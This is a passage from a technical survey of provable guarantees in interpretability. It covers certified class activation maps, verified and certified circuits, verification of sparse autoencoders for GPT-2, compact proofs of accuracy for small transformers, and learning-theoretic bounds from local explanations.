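The seven-layer network has 17.2 million parameters, and its figures come from only three images per dataset. All the convolutional networks used certified training, which makes verification easier, and there is no ordinarily trained network of the same size for comparison.

An explanation of 457 pixels covers 58% of an MNIST image, too much to be informative. De Palma and colleagues suggest looking at the pixels with counterexamples, which in one of their images point to a recognisable change from one digit to another. But the verifier can prove that the prediction stays the same only if the undecided pixels are fixed too, so the pixels with counterexamples are easier to interpret but carry no guarantee on their own.

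### Certifying that a saliency map stays the same

A different kind of proof starts from an existing explanation and shows that small input changes cannot alter it. *Certified Interpretability Robustness for Class Activation Mapping* (Gu, Weng and colleagues, 2023) does this for class activation maps, which Boopathy and colleagues used in training. It proves that the k highest entries of the map stay in the same places for every input change up to a stated size.

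The method bounds each entry of the map from above and below over the whole box of inputs. The original top k entries cannot change if each one's lower bound is at least as high as the upper bound of every entry outside the top k. Suppose the top two entries are 8 and 6 and the next is 3. If each can move by 1, the second entry stays at 5 or more and the third at 4 or less, so the top two are certified. If each can move by 2, the ranges of the second and third entries overlap, so the method cannot certify the top two.

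Gu and colleagues tested a network with four convolutional layers on 200 traffic signs of two types. The smallest change an attack needed to disturb the top 15 entries was typically 4.7 to 5 times the certified radius, excluding nine images with very large ratios. Each certificate took about a minute to compute. For one "no entry" sign, the certified radius was 0.0009. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is less than a quarter of one brightness level in an ordinary image file, so the certificate covers no other image that such a file could store.

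This certificate does not guarantee the classification, which needs a separate proof. It also does not show that the map is faithful, since a map that highlighted the centre of every image would be perfectly stable. A sufficient explanation is a proved statement about the prediction, but the explanation for a nearby input may use completely different features.

### Circuits with guarantees

A circuit is a subnetwork said to carry out some behaviour. Researchers usually test one by replacing the activations of all other components with constants, which is called patching, and checking on sample inputs that the output stays close to the full network's. Two papers from February 2026 offer different guarantees that go beyond the samples.

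#### Agreement with the full network

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) prove that a circuit's output stays within a set tolerance of the full network's for every input in a region. They join the circuit and the network into one larger network with a shared input, then use a verifier to bound the difference between the two outputs. To find a circuit, they remove components one at a time, as in the algorithm for features, and restore a component if the verifier can't prove the bound without it.

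They compared this with the same procedure run on sampled inputs, and produced 100 circuits with each method on each dataset. A component is a single neuron for MNIST and a convolutional filter for the other datasets. TaxiNet consists of runway images.

| Dataset | Components, sampled | Components, proved | Sampled circuits within tolerance over the whole region | Time, sampled | Time, proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
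| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 50 min |
| MNIST | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 10 min |
| GTSRB | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 17 min |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 3 min |

All the proved circuits stay within tolerance by construction. They need at most about three more components on average, so the main drawback is computing time. Hadad and colleagues can also let the patched values vary over everything the removed components could produce for inputs in a region. Circuits found with ordinary patching passed this test between 33% and 63% of the time.

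Minimality is harder to guarantee for circuits than for input features, because adding a component can make a circuit worse. Suppose a network outputs y + x − x, with a separate component for each term. Removing either x term alone changes the output, but removing both does not. A search that removes one component at a time therefore keeps all three. Hadad and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if the guarantee covers both inputs and patched values, the patching region contains the input region, and any combination of the possible patched values is itself possible.

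#### Stability under changes to the examples

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, deal with another weakness. A circuit for "crocodile" depends on the photographs used to find it, and exchanging a few of them can produce a different circuit. Their method adapts randomised smoothing, with deleted photographs in place of Gaussian noise. It runs any circuit-finding algorithm on 1,000 random subsamples, deleting each photograph with probability p, and keeps the components that appear in more than a share τ of the runs. The certificate, which holds with 99.9% confidence, follows from a short argument:

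1. Editing r photographs affects a run only if at least one of them survives deletion, which has probability 1 − pʳ.
2. A component's share of the runs can therefore fall by at most 1 − pʳ.
3. If τ − (1 − pʳ) is at least one half, most runs still include the component after the edits.

With their usual settings for images, p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, the share stays above 0.55 after one edit. After two edits it could fall to 0.31, so the certified radius is one photograph. Larger collections of examples allow larger radii, up to 59.

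The method might not certify the same component again after the edit, contrary to the stronger guarantee in the paper's theorem. Suppose the circuit-finding algorithm includes a component unless one particular photograph is present. Without that photograph, the component appears in every run. If someone adds it, the component appears only in the 60% of runs that delete the photograph, which is below the 95% threshold, so the method drops the component. Only the majority guarantee in step 3 still holds.

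A circuit can be perfectly stable without matching the network, because an algorithm that always returned the same components would also be perfectly stable. Anani and colleagues therefore measured accuracy separately. On ImageNet, their certified circuits for a 101-layer ResNet classified 95% of images correctly using 34% of the components, while uncertified circuits classified 83% correctly using 70%. On ImageNet-A, a collection of difficult photographs, the certified circuits classified 94% correctly, compared with 7% for the full network.

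These accuracies are hard to interpret because each circuit was tested only on images of its own class. A circuit that output "crocodile" for every image would score 100% on crocodiles. The results for GPT-2 Small avoid this problem because the right answer differs from prompt to prompt. In choosing the right name, certified circuits needed 13% of the connections and uncertified ones 30%, both with 100% accuracy.

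The methods also differ in which networks they can handle. Hadad and colleagues' method depends on a verifier and is limited to small image networks, whereas Anani and colleagues' method only has to run the network and takes about 2.4 times as much computation as finding one circuit.

### Verifying the networks that stand in for a language model

Researchers often explain language models using a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder, meant to separate features in superposition. Both use a sparse form, in which the transcoder imitates the computation of one block. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) call them interpretable replacement networks and argue that their faithfulness needs proof, because researchers usually test it only on unaltered text.

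#### The theorem and its assumptions

Despite the paper's title, its formal result does not show that replacement networks must be unfaithful. It shows that a method for checking them is sound. If the method reports a bound δ for a box of activations, then no activation in the box makes any output of the replacement differ by more than δ from what it should reproduce. For a transcoder, the method works as follows:

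1. Compute the range of each feature's input, which is exact for a box.
2. Over that range, enclose the activation function between two parallel straight lines.
3. Combine the remaining linear steps into one matrix, subtract the result from similar bounds on the original block, and read off the largest possible difference.

Combining the steps cuts both time and memory by a factor equal to the number of features divided by the number of dimensions in the layer. For GPT-2, this factor is 24,576 / 768 = 32.

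The theorem covers one layer at a time and takes the box as given. Ladner and Althoff build each box from the activations that paraphrases of a sentence produce at that layer, rather than carrying a set of inputs through the whole model. The box may therefore contain activations that no sentence produces, and may miss activations from untested paraphrases. Extending the proof to the whole model would require every block's possible outputs to fit inside the next block's box. The current boxes are too small for this, by a factor of five at one layer of GPT-2.

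#### The experiments

Ladner and Althoff first measured how many of the 20 most active features change under paraphrase attacks. They compared the lists from before and after each attack by dividing the number of features in both by the number in either, so two lists that share 12 features score 12/28 = 0.43. They tested nine replacement networks for five small language models. With one word replaced by a synonym, the score in the worst layer ranged from 0.27 to 0.70, or about 8 to 16 shared features. When a language model rewrote the sentence, it ranged from 0.05 to 0.38. The 73% drop they emphasise is the worst of the nine results for a single synonym.

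In their leading example, a request to "culture a sample", replacing "someone" with "somebody" seems to remove every biological feature from the top eight. But the reported features come from a search through mixtures of the activations that such rewordings produce, not from the reworded sentence itself, and there may be no sentence that produces the mixture the search found.

Changed features also do not prove that the replacement is at fault, because the language model itself may be responding differently. GPT-2 changed its predicted next word for 21% of the single-synonym paraphrases. The bounds on δ address this by comparing the replacement with the original at the same activation. For GPT-2's sparse autoencoders, the typical certified difference was below 1 at layer 1, about as large as the changes that the attacks caused in the model's own activations. Both the certified differences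 and those found by attacks grew in later layers, so loose bounds cannot fully explain the increase.

Training the layer-6 autoencoder to reduce its certified difference cut the bound by about 90% and left an average of 13.9 features active, 81% fewer than before. But only two or three of the top 20 features were certain to stay there under attack. Ladner and Althoff attribute this to the fragility of GPT-2 itself, but the measure may also be too strict. With about 14 features active, a list of 20 must include some inactive ones. The proof also allows all of a feature's competing features to reach their maximum at once, which may be impossible for any single activation.

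Ladner and Althoff also point out that a replacement network can be faithful without being complete. If it has no feature for some unsafe concept, a person who reads its features will not notice when the model uses that concept.

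## Can an explanation bound a model's error on new data?

If a short explanation reproduces what a network does, the network is simple in at least one sense, and simple models tend to do about as well on new data as on their training data. Researchers have used this idea to bound the error of models that simple local explanations fit well, and to prove the accuracy of networks whose mechanism they understand. So far, these guarantees are useful only for small tasks or under strong assumptions.

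### Bounds from local explanations

Li, Nagarajan and colleagues (2020), in *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability*, study models that predict a number, and measure error by the average squared difference from the true value. Around each point they fit a simple explanation, such as a linear function. To test the explanations, they take a real input x, pick a random point near it, and use the explanation fitted at that point to predict the model's output at x. The average squared error of these predictions is the infidelity. With m training examples, the following holds with high probability:

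error on new data ≤ 4 × training error + 2 × infidelity on new data + 4 × infidelity on training data + O(B × ρ × R × ln m)

All outputs and labels lie between −B and B. R is the Rademacher complexity of the simple explanations, which typically shrinks like 1/√m, and ρ is the neighbourhood disjointedness factor. The multipliers come from passing from the model to its explanations and back:

1. The model's squared error is at most twice its squared difference from the explanation plus twice the explanation's squared error.
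2. The explanations' error on new data exceeds their error on the training data by at most the complexity term.
3. On the training data, the explanations' error is at most twice the infidelity plus twice the model's own error.

The complexity of the network itself never enters the bound. The price for this is ρ, which measures how little the neighbourhoods overlap:

ρ = ∫ √( (1/m) ∑ pᵢ(x′)² ) dx′,

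where pᵢ(x′) is the probability density of picking x′ as a neighbour of training example i.

If all the examples share one neighbourhood, every pᵢ is the same density p. The square root is then p, which integrates to 1, so ρ = 1. Every explanation must fit the model everywhere, so infidelity is low only if the model is close to linear. One linear explanation then works for all inputs, and the complexity term is about as small as for a linear model.

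If no two neighbourhoods overlap, only one pᵢ is above zero at any point. Each of the m examples adds 1/√m to the integral, so ρ = √m. A separate explanation for each example can match the model perfectly, but ρ cancels the 1/√m in R, so more data no longer shrinks the complexity term. With 10,000 examples, ρ lies between 1 and 100. In a simple case where each neighbourhood covers 2.5% of the data, ρ is about 6.3.

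Li and colleagues tested this with networks trained on small tabular datasets, using linear explanations and Gaussian neighbourhoods of various widths. At some widths, ρ grew only like m^0.2 and infidelity had not yet risen sharply. At those widths, the complexity term shrinks like m^−0.3 if the logarithm is ignored, so halving it takes about ten times as many examples.

Growth rates do not show how large the whole bound is, and the multipliers alone make it loose. If the labels have a variance of 1, the training error is 0.1 and the infidelity is 0.05 on both sets of data, the first three terms add up to 0.7. Always predicting the average label gives an error of 1, so the bound is informative only if the complexity term is below 0.3. Li and colleagues acknowledge that practical neighbourhoods for images may hardly overlap, which would make the bound trivial.

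They also prove that a similar complexity term limits how much worse explanations perform on new inputs than on the finite sample they were fitted to. In most of their experiments, this gap shrank as the neighbourhoods widened.

An explanation can have high fidelity to a model that is not robust. For example, a linear explanation can match a linear function with a slope of 100 exactly, but any change in the input changes the function's output by 100 times as much. Linear explanations fit well wherever the slope changes slowly, even if it is steep.

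### Turning a mechanism into a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) use an account of how a particular network works internally to write a program that computes a lower bound on the network's true accuracy from its weights. They prove that the bound holds for any weights. A mistaken account can therefore make the bound low but not false. Running the program completes the proof, so a faster program gives a more compact proof.

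The researchers trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of K numbers. Each model has a single attention layer and a direct path from the last number to the output, with nothing else between input and output. With K = 4 and numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible sequences. The models' average accuracy was 99.92%.

The networks attend more to larger numbers and copy what they attend to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention relative to the others by about 3.4. In the sequence 50, 49, 49, 49, the 50 gets about 53% of the attention (3.4 parts, against 3 for the rest). If the other numbers are all 47, it gets about 93%. The order of the numbers and the direct path hardly matter.

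The brute-force proof ignores all this and runs the network on every sequence. The other proofs use the mechanism to check fewer cases:

| Proof | Estimated operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Checks triples of numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Checks pairs of numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Checks pairs, without regrouping | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Checks pairs, with simplified attention scores | 4 million | 67.5% |

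The proof with triples relies on attention producing a weighted average. For the sequence 9, 4, 20, 7, it is enough to check sequences made from the largest number (20), the last number (7) and copies of either 9 or 4. If the network is right on all of these, it is right on the original. This takes about four million times less computation than brute force, and the accuracy it proves is less than five points lower.

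The proof with pairs goes further by treating all numbers well below the largest alike and assuming the worst case for them. It also bounds parts of the network separately, which can ignore how they are related. Suppose one part contributes 5 in case A and −5 in case B, while another contributes within 0.1 of −4 in A and within 0.1 of 6 in B. The total is always at least 0.9. Bounding the parts separately adds the −5 from case B to the −4.1 from case A, giving a bound of −9.1. Regrouping avoids this by moving the second part's averages, −4 and 6, into the first part. The first part is then 1 in both cases, the remainder is at least −0.1, and the bound is 0.9. In the experiments, regrouping doubled the proved accuracy.

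#### Why small errors accumulate

No explanation of a network is exact, and a proof based on one has to assume that whatever it leaves out causes the largest possible error. If 100 omitted terms each have size 0.01 and random signs, they typically add up to about 0.1. Without a proof that the signs differ, the bound must allow for a total of 1, which may exceed the margin.

Gross and colleagues met this problem in the attention scores, which come from multiplying several matrices. Each matrix is close to a very simple one, and so is their product. But when they simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the remaining differences combined in the worst possible way, the error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the accuracy bound became trivial. Networks in which the simple part of the attention scores was more dominant had tighter bounds for the same amount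 of computation, so the bound reflects how well the explanation fits.

Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up in practice. They suggest replacing worst-case proofs with heuristic estimates of the typical case, though these estimates would not be guarantees.

### Later compact proofs

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used compact proofs to choose between explanations. Their networks receive two reorderings of five objects and have to work out the result of applying both. There are 120 reorderings, so there are 14,400 pairs. Earlier researchers had proposed two different explanations of how such networks solve the task, and Wu and colleagues proposed a third that combines elements of both. Their proof has three steps:

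1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. Because of its symmetry, a single run gives its margin for every pair.
2. Bound how far the real network's scores can depart from the idealised ones.
3. Count the pairs for which the margin is larger than this departure.

Across 100 networks, proofs based on the new explanation took 0.75 seconds each, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. They proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks and nothing for roughly half. Many of the networks where they failed did not work as the explanation described. A proof based on one of the earlier explanations gave a bound of 0% every time. But Wu and colleagues caution that a poor bound is only weak evidence against an explanation, because someone might find a better proof based on the same explanation.

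Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, compared interpretability methods using criteria from the philosophy of science and judged compact proofs promising because they take many of these criteria into account. (Jaburi also worked on the proofs for reorderings.)

Someone had to write each of these proofs by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) sets out how to build one automatically from a crosscoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but describes many layers with a single set of features. The error bound at each layer is the previous layer's bound times the layer's Lipschitz constant, plus the new error that layer adds. If every layer adds 0.01, the bound after ten layers is about 10 when each Lipschitz constant is 2, and 0.1 when each is 1. This method might therefore work better for networks that limit the Lipschitz constant of each layer.

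In that study's small language models, the bound was vacuous for the whole model but not within a single attention-free layer. Part of the error arises when several features act on the same unit. Penalising this during the crosscoder's training raised the strongest feature's average share of a unit's input from 30% to 60%, with almost no loss in reconstruction quality. The proof also concerns loss on the training dataset, so even a tight bound would not by itself limit the error on new text.

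### Known and unknown distributions

Gross and colleagues' proof about a network trained to find the largest of four numbers covers new data because they specify the input distribution completely, with every sequence equally likely. The network's accuracy is then an average over a known, finite list of sequences. The proof bounds this average with certainty and without sampling error, regardless of which sequences the network saw in training.

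The theorem of Li and colleagues, like the bounds that use robustness alone, applies to an unknown distribution observed only through samples, so it holds only with high probability. Nobody can write down the distribution of photographs, so a compact proof for an image classifier would have to cover either an invented distribution or a fixed set of images. A proof for a fixed set would not by itself bound the classifier's error on new images.

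Even when the distribution is known, sampling is a strong alternative to proof. Testing 10,000 random sequences gives a margin of error of 1.4 points, the same as a held-out test set of that size, and requires no understanding of the network. A compact proof makes the bound certain and also tests the explanation. Neither method protects against an attacker who can choose the input, since 95% accuracy still leaves more than 800,000 sequences on which the network may fail.

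### Training examples as a proof

A guarantee can also cover a single prediction. *Proofs as Explanations* (Blum, Hanneke and colleagues, 2025) explains a prediction with a "certificate", a small set of training examples. Every classifier in a chosen class that makes at most b mistakes on this set gives the new input the predicted label. Unlike a robustness certificate, this certificate proves that the label is correct, provided that the true labelling rule belongs to the chosen class and at most b training labels are wrong.

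Suppose the inputs are numbers and each rule in the class labels everything above some threshold positive. If all the training labels are right, a positive example at 3 proves that 5 is positive. If one label may be wrong, the proof needs two positive examples, say at 3 and 4.

For linear classifiers with d features and no wrong labels, d + 1 training examples are enough to prove a new point's label whenever the whole training set determines it. With two features, for example, a point inside a triangle of three positive examples must be positive. Other simple classes need far more examples. If exactly one of n items is positive, proving that an unlabelled item is the positive one requires showing that all the other n − 1 are negative.

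The hollow star number determines the worst case. It is the size of the largest set of labelled examples that no classifier in the class fits, but that some classifier would fit if any one example were removed. Adding an input with the wrong label to its shortest certificate produces a set with this same property, so the certificate's size is at most the hollow star number minus one.

The number of examples needed to certify a prediction depends on the input. Blum and colleagues define an input's certificate coefficient as the lowest error rate that any classifier in the class can have while mislabelling that input. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the true threshold is 0.5. A threshold rule that mislabels 0.6 must also mislabel everything between 0.5 and 0.6, so the coefficient is 0.1, and 29 examples give a 95% chance of a certificate. For 0.51, the coefficient is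 0.01, and the same chance requires 299 examples. Inputs near the true boundary are therefore the hardest to certify, much as inputs near a network's boundary have small certified radii.

Neither assumption is easy to check, and the first creates a problem for neural networks. A class of networks flexible enough to contain the true rule for photographs can probably also fit the training images while giving a new image any label, so no set of training images would determine that image's label. Blum and colleagues also give an example with linear classifiers where the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

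### Are overfitted models easier to explain?

In all the results above, a better explanation goes with a stronger guarantee. But Veglianti, Silvestri and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalizability vs. Counterfactual Explainability Trade-Off* that counterfactual explanations become easier to find when a model generalises badly. For a rejected loan application, a counterfactual might be the same application with a slightly higher income, which the model approves.

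Veglianti and colleagues call a counterfactual ε-valid if it changes the input by a distance of at most ε. They measure how easy one is to find as the probability that a random change of limited size flips the prediction. They estimate this probability as the share of a ball of radius ε around the input that lies across the decision boundary. With two features, ε = 1 and a straight boundary 0.5 from the input, the share is about 20%. At distance 0.2 it is 37%, and at distance 1 or more it is zero.

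Counterfactuals and robustness both depend on the distance to the decision boundary. A certified radius of at least ε means that the boundary is at least ε away, so no counterfactual exists within ε. Finding no random change that alters the prediction is weaker evidence of robustness, because random changes can miss a boundary that an attacker would find. For example, if an input has 3,072 features and a flat boundary lies a tenth of ε away, fewer than one in ten million random changes of size ε would cross it.

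In experiments on two tabular datasets, one on water quality and one on air quality, the average probability over the training points rose along with training accuracy. On the water data, the average distance to the boundary also fell. Networks trained with dropout had lower probabilities, but these rose too.

Veglianti and colleagues propose the average probability as a measure of overfitting, but they plot it against training accuracy, which also rises when a model learns something useful. Comparing it with the gap between training and test accuracy would be more direct. Large distances between training points and their counterfactuals do not ensure good generalisation either. Prach and Lampert's fully connected network had almost no counterfactuals within distance 1 of its training images, yet its certified accuracy was far lower on test images.

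The trade-off also concerns how easy counterfactuals are to find, not whether they are realistic. For an ordinary image classifier, the nearest counterfactual is usually an adversarial example, from which a person learns very little. Serrurier and colleagues' 1-Lipschitz networks instead produced recognisable changes to clothing and faces. Robustness may therefore make counterfactuals harder to find but more informative.
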